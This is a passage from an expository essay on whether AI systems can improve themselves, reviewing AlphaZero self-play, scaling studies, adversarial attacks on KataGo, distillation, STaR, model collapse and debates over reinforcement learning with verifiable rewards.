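Suppose a position has two legal moves, A and B. The network gives A a probability of 80 percent and B 20 percent, but it values the position after A at 0.1 and after B at 0.5. To keep the example simple, let *k* be 1 and assume that looking further ahead does not change these values. Both scores are zero on the first simulation, and the search breaks the tie by taking A.

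| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | A |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.40 | A |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.45 | B |
| 7 | 0.43 | 0.74 | B |
| 20 | 0.54 | 0.57 | B |

The search does not try B until the sixth simulation because B has a low probability. B turns out to be good, so the search mostly stays with it. Of the first 20 simulations, 7 go to A and 13 to B, so the search gives A 35 percent and B 65 percent. With 1,600 simulations, B would get about 95 percent.

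Suppose the program valued the original position at 0.2, then played B and won. The first term of the loss is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second is −(0.35 log 0.8 + 0.65 log 0.2), or 1.12 with natural logarithms. Training lowers the second term by moving probability from A to B. That term reaches its minimum, 0.65, when the network gives A 35 percent and B 65 percent.

If the network got that far, another search of 20 simulations would use 18 of them on B instead of 13, so it would explore more of what follows the better move. In practice a network never fits a single position so exactly, because it uses the same parameters for millions of positions. Sharing parameters also lets it evaluate positions it was not trained on.

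### Why each round starts higher

Search improves on the network's choices, and the network then learns from the search through *distillation*, which means training a model to reproduce the outputs of another model or a slower procedure. After training, the network can reproduce much of the improvement in one evaluation instead of 1,600. The next search starts with better probabilities and values, so it finds better moves with the same number of simulations.

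AlphaZero's teacher is the network together with the search, so a student network that only copies this teacher will beat the previous network. Zenil's argument that a perfect imitator is only a copy of its teacher still holds. The results of finished games tie the network's value estimates to the rules, so the training loop is not circular. Samuel's checkers program relied on a similar combination of look-ahead and results.

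Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed the same idea in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. They called it Expert Iteration, with the search as the expert and the network as its apprentice. They tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, and measured the two halves of the cycle separately.

The researchers first trained a network to imitate a search that used 10,000 simulations per move and no network. Playing without any search, the network won 87 of 162 games against that search, so it had lost almost none of the search's strength. When they then used the network to guide the search, the guided version won 97 percent of its games against the unguided one. Consulting the network halved the search's speed, but the extra time explains little of this advantage, because doubling the unguided search's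 simulations let it win only 56 percent of games against the original version. Later in training, networks playing without search comfortably beat the full searches from earlier in the same run.

The training target also mattered. Anthony and colleagues trained some networks to predict only the move the search chose, and others to predict how the search had divided its simulations among all the moves. Both kinds predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the second kind, which had also learned how serious different mistakes were, was about 50 Elo points stronger.

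AlphaGo Zero was much stronger with search than without it. After 40 days of training, its network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move, and 5,185 with search. If the Elo formula holds over a gap this wide, the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. Yet the network alone was almost as strong as the 2015 version of AlphaGo, rated 3,144, which had used search and 176 GPUs to beat the European champion.

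*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) places both programs in an older family of methods called policy iteration. A *policy* is a rule for choosing moves. The simplest version improves a policy by looking one move ahead, while tree search looks many moves ahead before each update. If the values are exact, every update produces a policy at least as good as the last. A neural network's values are only approximate, so the guarantee no longer holds.

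One thing that helped in practice was how AlphaZero's search combines values. Traditional chess programs work backwards from the best replies, as Samuel's checkers program did, so a single badly overrated position can decide the result of the search. Silver, Hubert and colleagues suggest in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) that AlphaZero's search suffers less from such errors because it averages over many positions, so the errors tend to cancel out.

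AlphaGo Zero also tested each new network, adopting it for self-play only if it won more than 55 percent of 400 games against the current best. A network of equal strength would pass by luck about 2 percent of the time. AlphaZero dropped the test and always used its latest network, and Anthony's team did not need a test either. So in these games, self-play was reliable enough to keep producing stronger networks without a check that each one was better than the last.

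The loop stops improving the network when search no longer changes the moves the network would choose. The network has reached a *fixed point*, a state that repeating the procedure leaves unchanged. Perfect play is a fixed point, but a program can also reach one while its play is far from perfect.

### The matches

All the matches in the table lasted 100 games.

| Program | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Wins–draws–losses |
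|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 4.9 million | 3 days | AlphaGo Lee | 100–0–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 40 days | AlphaGo Master | 89–0–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28–72–0 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90–2–8 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero, 3-day version | 60–0–40 |

AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in 2016. AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals. Stockfish and Elmo were recent world computer champions in chess and shogi. People had refined chess and shogi programs for decades, while AlphaZero used nearly the same settings for Go, chess and shogi. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong.

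AlphaZero's training times are short because DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate the games. Nine hours on 5,000 chips is equivalent to about five years on one. The chess result also depends on the match conditions, since the two programs ran on different kinds of hardware that are hard to compare. But AlphaZero searched only about 80,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million, so it did not win by examining more positions.

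To test whether human games would have helped, Silver and colleagues at DeepMind also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design to predict the moves of strong human players. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting professional moves, but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours. The two had learned different things. AlphaGo Zero, for example, was late to understand ladders, a kind of running capture that human beginners learn almost at once.

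### What people supplied

Both programs still depended on several inputs from outside:

- **Exact rules.** The programs knew which moves were legal in every position.
- **A perfect simulator.** Because the rules determine the position after any sequence of moves, the search could try out millions of continuations without error.
- **A certain result.** Every finished game had an indisputable winner or was a draw. Language models that practise on problems of their own often have no such evaluator.
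- **Compute.** DeepMind provided the chips, and no version of either program became better at making or buying them.
- **The learning algorithm.** People wrote the search formula, the loss and the training schedule, and self-play changed none of them.

Some smaller inputs proved unnecessary. A Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing its value, and AlphaGo Zero used this to get eight training examples from each position. AlphaZero did not, and it still beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero, although it also trained on four times as many games. DeepMind's later program MuZero learned to predict the consequences of its moves instead of using the simulator in its search, but it still needed real games with real results.

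The network's design mattered much more. When Silver and colleagues trained different designs on the same self-play games, a layout that people had developed for image recognition added over 600 Elo points. Merging two separate networks, one for choosing moves and one for evaluating positions, added about another 600. For comparison, the final AlphaGo Zero was rated about 1,450 points above AlphaGo Lee. These figures come from different experiments, so you can't simply subtract them, but people's design work probably accounts for much of the advance from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Zero.

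Within each run, the architecture, rules and algorithm stayed the same from the first day, when the program played at random, to the last. They made the improvement possible, but they cannot explain why the later network was stronger than the earlier one. The parameters changed, through games the program played against itself. The view that extra ability comes from outside therefore explains the differences between these programs better than it explains the improvement within each run.

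The closest thing to an improvement in method came between AlphaGo Zero's two training runs. DeepMind tuned the search settings with an automatic procedure, and repeated the tuning for the 40-day run using the network from the three-day run. The earlier network thus helped adjust the process that trained its successor, although people chose what to tune and when.

### Strength gained per unit of compute

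A stronger network guides a better search, which produces better training data, so one might expect improvement to become easier as training continues. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) provides the best evidence on this. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero networks of different sizes on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots of them, and ran about 700 million games to rate the snapshots.

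On each board, the best strength achievable with a given amount of compute stayed close to random play up to a threshold, then rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, then flattened at perfect play. Jones could identify perfect play because another program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

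The middle of the curve counts against a recursive gain, because each 500-point improvement a network makes on itself takes ten times as much compute as the one before. A network that has used 1 unit of compute needs 9 more to gain 500 points, then 90 more to gain the next 500.

Jones's curve joins the best results from separate runs with networks of different sizes, so it doesn't directly compare old and new improvers. Still, if stronger networks had greatly reduced the compute needed for further improvement, the curve should have bent upwards. A straight line fitted it well until it reached the ceiling.

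On the straight part, a network needs about twice its opponent's compute to win two-thirds of the games. Jones points out that a simple lottery gives the same result. If each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins, a player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two-thirds of the time. Jones says the resemblance may be a coincidence. Even so, the lottery players learn nothing, so a steady return on compute does not show that a program is becoming a better learner.

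The network's feedback to the search is still essential. A network that imitates a fixed search can become little stronger than that search, as the first experiment by Anthony and colleagues showed. Letting each new network guide the search raises this limit each time. In these games, the loop allows improvement to continue but does not reduce the computation it requires.

Distillation does reduce the compute needed for strong *play*. Jones found that a network with ten times as much training needs only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well. Developers train the network once, but it has to search on every move.

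Other games show a similar pattern. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) rated 1,326 AlphaZero agents in Connect Four and 714 in Pentago, where players try to line up five pieces on a board with rotating quarters. Strength grew with network size and compute at almost the same rates in both games, even though the two differ a good deal in length and number of available moves.

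However, more compute does not always help. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that in checkers and the board game Oware, playing strength rose with network size up to a point, then fell. The Oware networks had not reached perfect play, since others trained with different settings did better.

The likely cause is the kind of position that the games produce. Checkers and Oware remove pieces until few remain, so many games end in the same simple positions. The largest Oware network got better at judging these late positions throughout its training, but its judgement of openings, which matter far more, improved at first and then got worse. This happened even though the rules scored every game correctly, so exact scoring is not enough to keep self-play improving.

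### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

Google DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero as "arguably the strongest Go player in history". One objection is that a program trained only against itself may have learned only to beat itself. Elo ratings can hide this because they assume that if A beats B and B beats C, A will also beat C. That assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, where rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock loses to paper.

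The matches against Stockfish and AlphaGo Lee rule out the simplest form of the objection, since neither program took part in the training. But both were built to play well in general. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes opponents trained only to beat one particular program.

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns through self-play much as AlphaZero does. An attacking program, or adversary, played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position, which helped it predict replies, but it had no access to the network's parameters.

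The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo used little or no search, and a simple rule about passing stopped it. The researchers then trained a second adversary with about 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. In Go, a group of stones is captured when no empty point is left next to it. The second adversary got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

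This adversary won 97 percent of its games against KataGo, with KataGo using enough search to play well above the level of the best humans. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 36 games out of 50. Yet the adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. A Go expert on the team learned its strategy from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program. The expert even won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start.

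KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions in which the attack was under way. The old adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47 percent of its games against the new KataGo by using a slightly different ring.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly, training new adversaries against each defended program.

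- **Training on known attacks.** They tested KataGo's own defence after more than twice as much training. A new adversary still won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version, which was searching 65,536 positions per move. Another found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version, which gave away two stones for no reason.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** They alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the adversaries it had trained against, but one last adversary won 42 percent of games against it at the same high search setting.
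- **A different architecture.** They trained a new Go program built on a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, instead of a convolutional one. It reached roughly the level of top human players, and an adversary beat it in 78 percent of games.

The third result makes the convolutional architecture an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. An opponent with the same strengths and blind spots has no reason to try a strategy that both sides misjudge, so the program can settle into a fixed point that contains a serious mistake. Neumann and Gros's findings fit this explanation. In Connect Four, their networks judged common positions more accurately than rare ones, even though the rare ones were usually simpler.

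These attacks show that a successor can be much stronger on average without being better at everything. KataGo still beats professionals in ordinary games, and the fact that amateurs can beat an adversary that beats KataGo doesn't mean they play better than KataGo. When Wang and colleagues tried their second adversary on older versions of KataGo, it worked well against a version from partway through training and poorly against a much earlier one. The stronger program had a weakness that its weaker predecessor apparently lacked, or at least had in a different form.

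They also add a condition to the view that improvement goes only as far as it can be checked. A system needs a reliable evaluator and also candidates or opponents varied enough to reveal its errors. KataGo's evaluator was exact, since the rules scored every game correctly, but self-play rarely produced the games that would have exposed the mistake. More varied opponents might help, and researchers have proposed training populations of players that differ from one another.

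A self-play system could in principle produce such opponents itself, since the adversaries learned by nearly the same method as KataGo and with less compute. But in the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. At that ratio, a program that removed its weaknesses this way would spend about 95 percent of its compute looking for them.

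## Models that generate training data for stronger models

Developers train language models (students) on text written by other models (teachers). Self-play works in Go because the rules determine who wins, but nothing comparable determines whether a teacher's essay is good or its diagnosis is sound. *From AGI to ASI* considers it plausible that AI systems already produce or select better training data for their successors.

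Zenil argued that perfect imitation only copies the teacher, so a student that outperforms its teacher must draw on another source. Experiments have isolated three possible sources: a filter that removes wrong answers, a method that cancels out the mistakes of many teachers, and knowledge the student already had.

### Keeping the reasoning that reaches a right answer

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a language model called GPT-J teach itself to reason step by step. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, repeats four steps:

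1. Show the model about ten worked examples, then have it write out its reasoning and an answer for each question in a large set.
2. Keep the reasoning only if it ends in the known right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, give it the right answer as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads there. If it succeeds, keep the reasoning but delete the hint.
4. Train the original model on everything kept, and use the result for the next round.

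On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five possible answers each, GPT-J got 36.6 percent right from the worked examples alone and 72.5 percent after training with STaR. GPT-3, which is 30 times as large, scored 73.0 percent after training on the answers without any reasoning.

People supplied the answers to the 9,741 training questions. Each question has five options, so the answers contain at most about 22,600 bits, or less than three kilobytes. When the researchers trained GPT-J to give these answers directly, it reached only 60.0 percent. The other 12.5 points came from the ten worked examples and the reasoning that the model wrote itself.

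The loop stops once the model no longer solves new training questions, because it can't learn from questions it fails. Hints delay this by letting the model learn from 86.7 percent of the questions, compared with 69.7 percent without them. They helped much less with grade-school mathematics, where STaR raised accuracy from 3.1 to only 10.7 percent. GPT-2, an older model, was too weak to start the loop even on addition.

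STaR's filter also checks the answer but not the reasoning, and a random guess on a five-choice question is right one time in five. Zelikman and colleagues tried making the model's attempts more random to collect more right answers, but the resulting models were worse because more of those answers came from bad reasoning.

V-STaR, a later method, wastes less data by also using the wrong solutions to train a second model that judges answers. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that this improved accuracy by 4 to 17 percent on common coding and mathematics tests. However, rewarding only right answers can damage calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that this often happens with STaR.

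### Cancelling out the teachers' mistakes

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models on written records of human chess games, without giving them access to the board or the rules. One model learned only from players rated up to 1,000, another from those up to 1,300 and a third from those up to 1,500. The first two reached a rating of about 1,500, well above anyone in their training data, but the third did not surpass the players it learned from.

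The improvement depended on *temperature*, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable option. Suppose every player in some position finds the best move 40 percent of the time and otherwise picks at random among six bad ones, so each bad move gets 10 percent. A model that copies the players exactly will also play the best move 40 percent of the time. At a temperature near zero, the model always plays the players' most common move, which is the best one.

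Voting fails when the teachers share a mistake. If all the errors in this example fell on the same bad move, that move would get 60 percent and the low-temperature model would always play it. This may be why the third model did not improve. The researchers found less variety in its teachers' games. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a 1,500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1,500 player does not resemble a 2,000 player who makes random errors.

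In the chess experiment, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched the first choice of the chess program Stockfish from 22.6 to 29.6 percent. Much of the benefit came from large improvements in a few positions. The researchers stress that lowering the temperature removes errors, and that the result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

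This gain is also hard to repeat. A student that always plays the most common move rarely varies its moves in a given position, so a second student trained on its games would have little to average out.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a student can beat all its teachers if each teacher is good at a different kind of position. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this skill selection and adds a third route, skill generalization. Both routes depend on varied teachers, which one model copying itself does not provide.

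### Knowledge the student already has

A teacher can also be weaker than its student from the start. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They then measured

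(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy),

where the ceiling is the accuracy that the large model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered half of the gap.

On standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap between that model's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. This rose to nearly 80 percent when the training also rewarded GPT-4 for keeping its own confident answers when they differed from the weaker model's labels. Results were much worse on predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. Anthropic has since used AI agents to research the general problem of training stronger models with weaker ones.

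GPT-4 had already learned a great deal from human text, so the weak teacher's labels mainly had to indicate which task to do. The teacher therefore brought out ability that GPT-4 already had rather than designing it.

Microsoft used GPT-4o to generate much of the training data for phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from 2024. Microsoft reported that phi-4 scored 56.1 percent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 50.6 percent for GPT-4o. But on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, phi-4 scored 3.0 percent and GPT-4o scored 39.4 percent.

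The way the training data was made may explain this contrast. Phi-4's developers had models criticise and revise drafts, compared several answers to the same question and ran code to test it, rather than simply copying GPT-4o's first answers. They also trained phi-4 on selected web pages and books. GPT-4o produces better training data by working through many steps than by answering once, but none of these steps would let a small model store as many facts as a large one.

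### Model collapse

If developers train each model on unfiltered output from the last, quality falls. A bell curve shows why. Start with a normal distribution of variance *σ*², draw *n* samples, fit a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, and repeat with samples from the new curve. The fitted mean always lies in the middle of the samples, so they are slightly closer to it than to the true mean. The fitted variance is therefore, on average, (1 − 1/*n*) times the old one. After *k* generations,

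expected variance = (1 − 1/*n*)^*k* *σ*².

With 100 samples per generation, an average of about 37 percent of the variance (0.99¹⁰⁰) remains after 100 generations. Most runs keep less than that, and the median run keeps only about 13 percent, because a few runs that keep much more raise the average.

Correcting the formula's bias would keep the average variance constant, but the variance in a typical run would still shrink because random gains and losses multiply. For example, a 20 percent rise followed by a 20 percent fall leaves 96 percent of the original variance. Rare outcomes disappear first, since an outcome with a one-in-a-thousand chance is missing from about 90 percent of samples of 100, and a model trained on one of those samples may stop producing it.

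In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a language model on text generated by the previous one, and the output drifted into repetitive nonsense. When they kept 10 percent of the original human text in each round, the decline was much smaller.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers do not usually throw away old data. They kept the real data and every generation's output, and training no longer collapsed. In a simple linear model, they proved that the error from sampling grows in proportion to the number of generations if each replaces the last. If the data accumulates, the error never exceeds

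1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.64

times its first value. The result agrees with Zenil's analysis of outside data. If every generation adds as much text as there was real data, the real share falls to a half, then a third, then a quarter, which is the sequence for which he found that the original error disappears.

Shumailov's result therefore applies to a training method that developers can avoid. But accumulating data only prevents decline. For a student to improve, some of the new data has to be better than what the teacher usually produces.

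### When a model grades its own answers

STaR used an answer key, but a model can improve without one if it is better at judging answers than at giving them. In *Mind the Gap*, Yuda Song and colleagues (2024) measured this *generation-verification gap*, which is the accuracy of the answers a model keeps after grading them minus the accuracy of all its answers. If half of a model's answers are right and two-thirds of the answers it keeps are right, the gap is about 17 percentage points.

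The gap, measured relative to the room left for improvement, grew with the compute used to train the model, at least for some ways of grading. This would support the view that better designers keep producing better ones. But there was no useful gap on factual questions, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it, and self-training used up the gap after two or three rounds. The models' answers also became less varied.

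*Self-Improvement in Language Models: The Sharpening Mechanism* (Audrey Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how using a model's own probabilities as the training reward can *sharpen* its distribution, shifting probability towards the answers that were already most likely. For example, raising probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 percent to the fourth power and rescaling them gives 58, 34 and 9 percent. This improves accuracy if the most likely answer is right, but reduces it if the right answer is in second place. A sharpened model also needs fewer attempts to find a good answer.

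### Does reinforcement learning add ability or bring it out?

The best-known dispute about self-generated data concerns *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program sets the reward by checking the model's final answers. Developers use this method to train models that reason at length before answering, and it greatly improves their results in mathematics and coding. STaR is a simplified form of it.

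Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether the trained models could solve anything that their *base models*, the versions before this training, could not. They used pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* per attempt, its chance of success in *k* attempts is

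1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A base model might solve each of 100 problems in 5 percent of its attempts. After training, it might solve 60 of them in 90 percent of attempts and never solve the other 40. Its pass@1 would rise from 5 to 54 percent, but its pass@256 would fall from nearly 100 percent to 60.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and problems with pictures. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test with 128 attempts per problem, the share of problems solved by a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version's. The researchers also read the base model's reasoning on 25 grade-school problems that it rarely got right and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses did not explain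 the result.

By contrast, a student trained on reasoning from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every *k*. Yue and colleagues concluded that a teacher can add new ways of reasoning, whereas current reinforcement learning mostly makes existing ones more reliable.

#### Why training misses the hardest problems

A common training method, GRPO, has a model attempt each problem several times and scores each attempt as

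(its reward − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if every attempt at a problem fails, each reward equals the average, so every score is zero. The model learns nothing from that problem. If it succeeds once in a thousand tries on average, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is less than 1 percent.

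Cai and colleagues got round this by having a teacher write solutions to 20 problems at the edge of the model's ability before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The gain relied on a small amount of help from outside the model.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that training can also make a model's answers less varied without a teacher. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256, so further practice on that problem can barely raise pass@256 but can reduce variety. Extending training from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised average pass@1 on two tests only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256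 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Unlike GRPO, this training lowered the probability of every failed attempt. Their final method, which adds a little practice on other problems, raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, from 53.3 to 63.3 percent, a gain of only three problems out of 30. On the other three tests, the gains were between zero and 0.4 points.

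#### ProRL and prolonged training

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia made the best-known case that training can give a model new abilities in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, coding, science and logic puzzles. They periodically reset the reference copy that stops a model from drifting too far during training. The trained model succeeded almost every time on some puzzles that the base model never solved, however often it tried. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) offers a way to reconcile this with Yue's result, arguing that early training narrows what a model can solve and prolonged training can widen it.

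Longer training does not always help, however. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which Liu co-authored, compared models before and after reinforcement learning and found that more questions went from having verified solutions to having none than the reverse.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, then tested whether the published crossovers were real. Base models tend to write too much and reach the length limit before they answer, so the limit can create or hide a crossover. Yang retested nine public models at ordinary length limits, and none showed a statistically significant crossover after correction for multiple tests. Yang then retested two of the nine, DeepScaleR and ProRL, along with two 7-billion-parameter models, using a much higher limit and 1,060 new competition problems.

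| Trained model | Parameters | Lead over base model, 1 attempt | Lead, 128 attempts | Secure crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | 7.6 points | −2.0 points | yes |
| ProRL | 1.5 billion | 11.4 points | −2.1 points | yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7 billion | 5.3 points | 0.8 points | no |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | 3.7 points | −0.1 points | no |

ProRL's loss of ability in competition mathematics shows that one model can gain new abilities in some areas while losing old ones in others. It does not refute ProRL's gains on logic puzzles, which Yang did not test.

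The losses come from a few problems. ProRL's base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Across the models Yang studied, the trained model never solved about 2 to 3 percent of the problems that the base model could solve, and instead repeated the same wrong answer. On average, training helped with hard problems. In a separate experiment with up to 4,096 attempts, all four models trained with GRPO fell behind their base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind, while a model trained to imitate solutions stayed ahead throughout.

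#### More than sharpening

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares reinforcement learning with directly sharpening the base model's preferences, using a 4-billion-parameter model. The two methods should work equally well if reinforcement learning only sharpens those preferences. On a fairly easy set of mathematics problems, direct sharpening raised accuracy from 71.1 to 73.5 percent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4 percent. On AIME problems, direct sharpening gave no consistent gain.

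The base model then wrote its own solutions, but the trained model's choice was used wherever the two favored different next words. This changed only about 4 percent of the text but recovered 90.5 percent of the gain from training. Starting every solution with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35 percent of the gain by itself. In 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5 percent of the problems, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model.

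The base model could evidently carry out most of the steps, and training changed a few of its decisions. This fits the claim that the base model already had the ability. But the changes reflect what the answer checker rewarded, rather than just making the base model's most likely choices more likely.

Training can also teach models to combine old skills in new ways. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) studied a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than the puzzles they had trained on, and used new arrangements of operations. They mastered balanced arrangements first and remained unreliable on some lopsided ones.

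#### The state of the question in 2026

For small models with standard training, most of the gain comes from more reliably solving problems that the base model can already solve sometimes. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a model got right only after training, and found that its base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. Yue's stronger claim, that such training stays within the limits of the base model, no longer holds as a general rule, because ProRL and the experiments by Chen and colleagues both provide evidence against it.

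The effect in larger models is less clear. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter model's lead on AIME disappeared with more attempts, but a 32-billion-parameter model kept its lead throughout. *LUMOS* (2026) suggests the reverse, that reinforcement learning builds real ability in small models but mainly makes larger ones more efficient. Leading AI systems are far stronger than any of these models, and *From AGI to ASI* lists new mathematical results among their achievements, so their base models do not limit them to the level of existing human work.

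Whether training creates an ability or only brings out an existing one is partly a question of degree. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal version of Rad and colleagues' point that training cannot reinforce a right answer that a model never proposes. But language models give almost every text some tiny probability, as AlphaZero's untrained network did with moves. With enough attempts, a program making random moves would play a brilliant game of Go, but no one would say that training it only brought out an ability it already had. The answer depends on how many attempts training saves and whether it would have been practical to make them.

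### Models that set their own problems

A model that has learned all it can from one set of problems needs harder ones. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a model write its own problems. The model proposed short programming puzzles, such as predicting a program's output or finding the input that produced it, and then tried to solve them. Running the program gave the correct answer. The model earned a reward for proposing puzzles that it usually failed but sometimes solved, and nothing for those it always or never solved.

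The training used no puzzles written by people, though the models had already learned from a great deal of human text and code. Average scores on outside tests of coding and mathematics rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 points for one with 7 billion and 13.2 points for one with 14 billion. Stronger models gained more from the same method, as would be expected if better designers keep producing better ones. But people built the larger models, and the comparison does not show that a model trained this way would gain more from a second run.

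*R-Zero* (2025), by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, extended the idea to mathematics problems in ordinary language, where answers cannot be checked simply by running code. One copy of a model, the challenger, wrote problems, and another, the solver, answered each one many times. The solver's most common answer counted as correct. Over three rounds, a 4-billion-parameter model gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests, most of it in the first round.

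The grading method helps explain why progress slowed. The challenger received the highest reward when the solver's answers were split about evenly, which is also when a majority vote is least reliable. As the problems got harder, the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79 percent in the first round to 63 percent in the third. Absolute Zero avoids this by running code to check answers, but this works only for problems that can be expressed in code.

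Later work has brought in outside material. *SPICE* (2025), by Bo Liu and colleagues at Meta, lets the challenger base both problems and answers on documents that the solver cannot see. The challenger therefore has reliable answers to questions that the solver finds hard, and new documents keep the problems varied. But the improvement draws on human writing again, so it cannot show how far a model could get by itself.

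### Experiments that could settle the dispute

A decisive test would start with problems that a base model cannot solve with a reasonable amount of compute. Failing 256 times is weak evidence of this, because a model that succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts has a 77 percent chance of failing that many in a row. If the model fails 4,096 times, its chance of success per attempt is probably below 0.07 percent. The problems should have answers that are nearly impossible to guess, such as proofs or programs with thorough tests, and none of the problems should appear in training.

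After reinforcement learning without a teacher, researchers would test the model on the same problems. If it solved many of them on the first try, training would have made them at least a thousand times easier to solve, and saying the ability was "already there" would mean very little. If it solved almost none, Yue's conclusion would hold for that method. Comparing equal numbers of attempts ignores the computing power used in training, so the base model should also get extra attempts that use the same amount.

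Such a study needs thousands of problems. Yang calculated that about a million attempts, split equally between a trained model and its base model, would detect one real crossover 88 percent of the time if spread over 4,000 problems, but only 49 percent of the time with 1,000.

Researchers could test for a recursive gain by using the trained model as the new base model and repeating the experiment with the same computing power, the same amount of outside information and a new set of problems that this model cannot solve. STaR, R-Zero and the models in *Mind the Gap* all gained less in later rounds. A method that made as many new problems solvable in the fifth round as in the first, with the same resources, would be the first real exception.

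## Compilers that compile themselves

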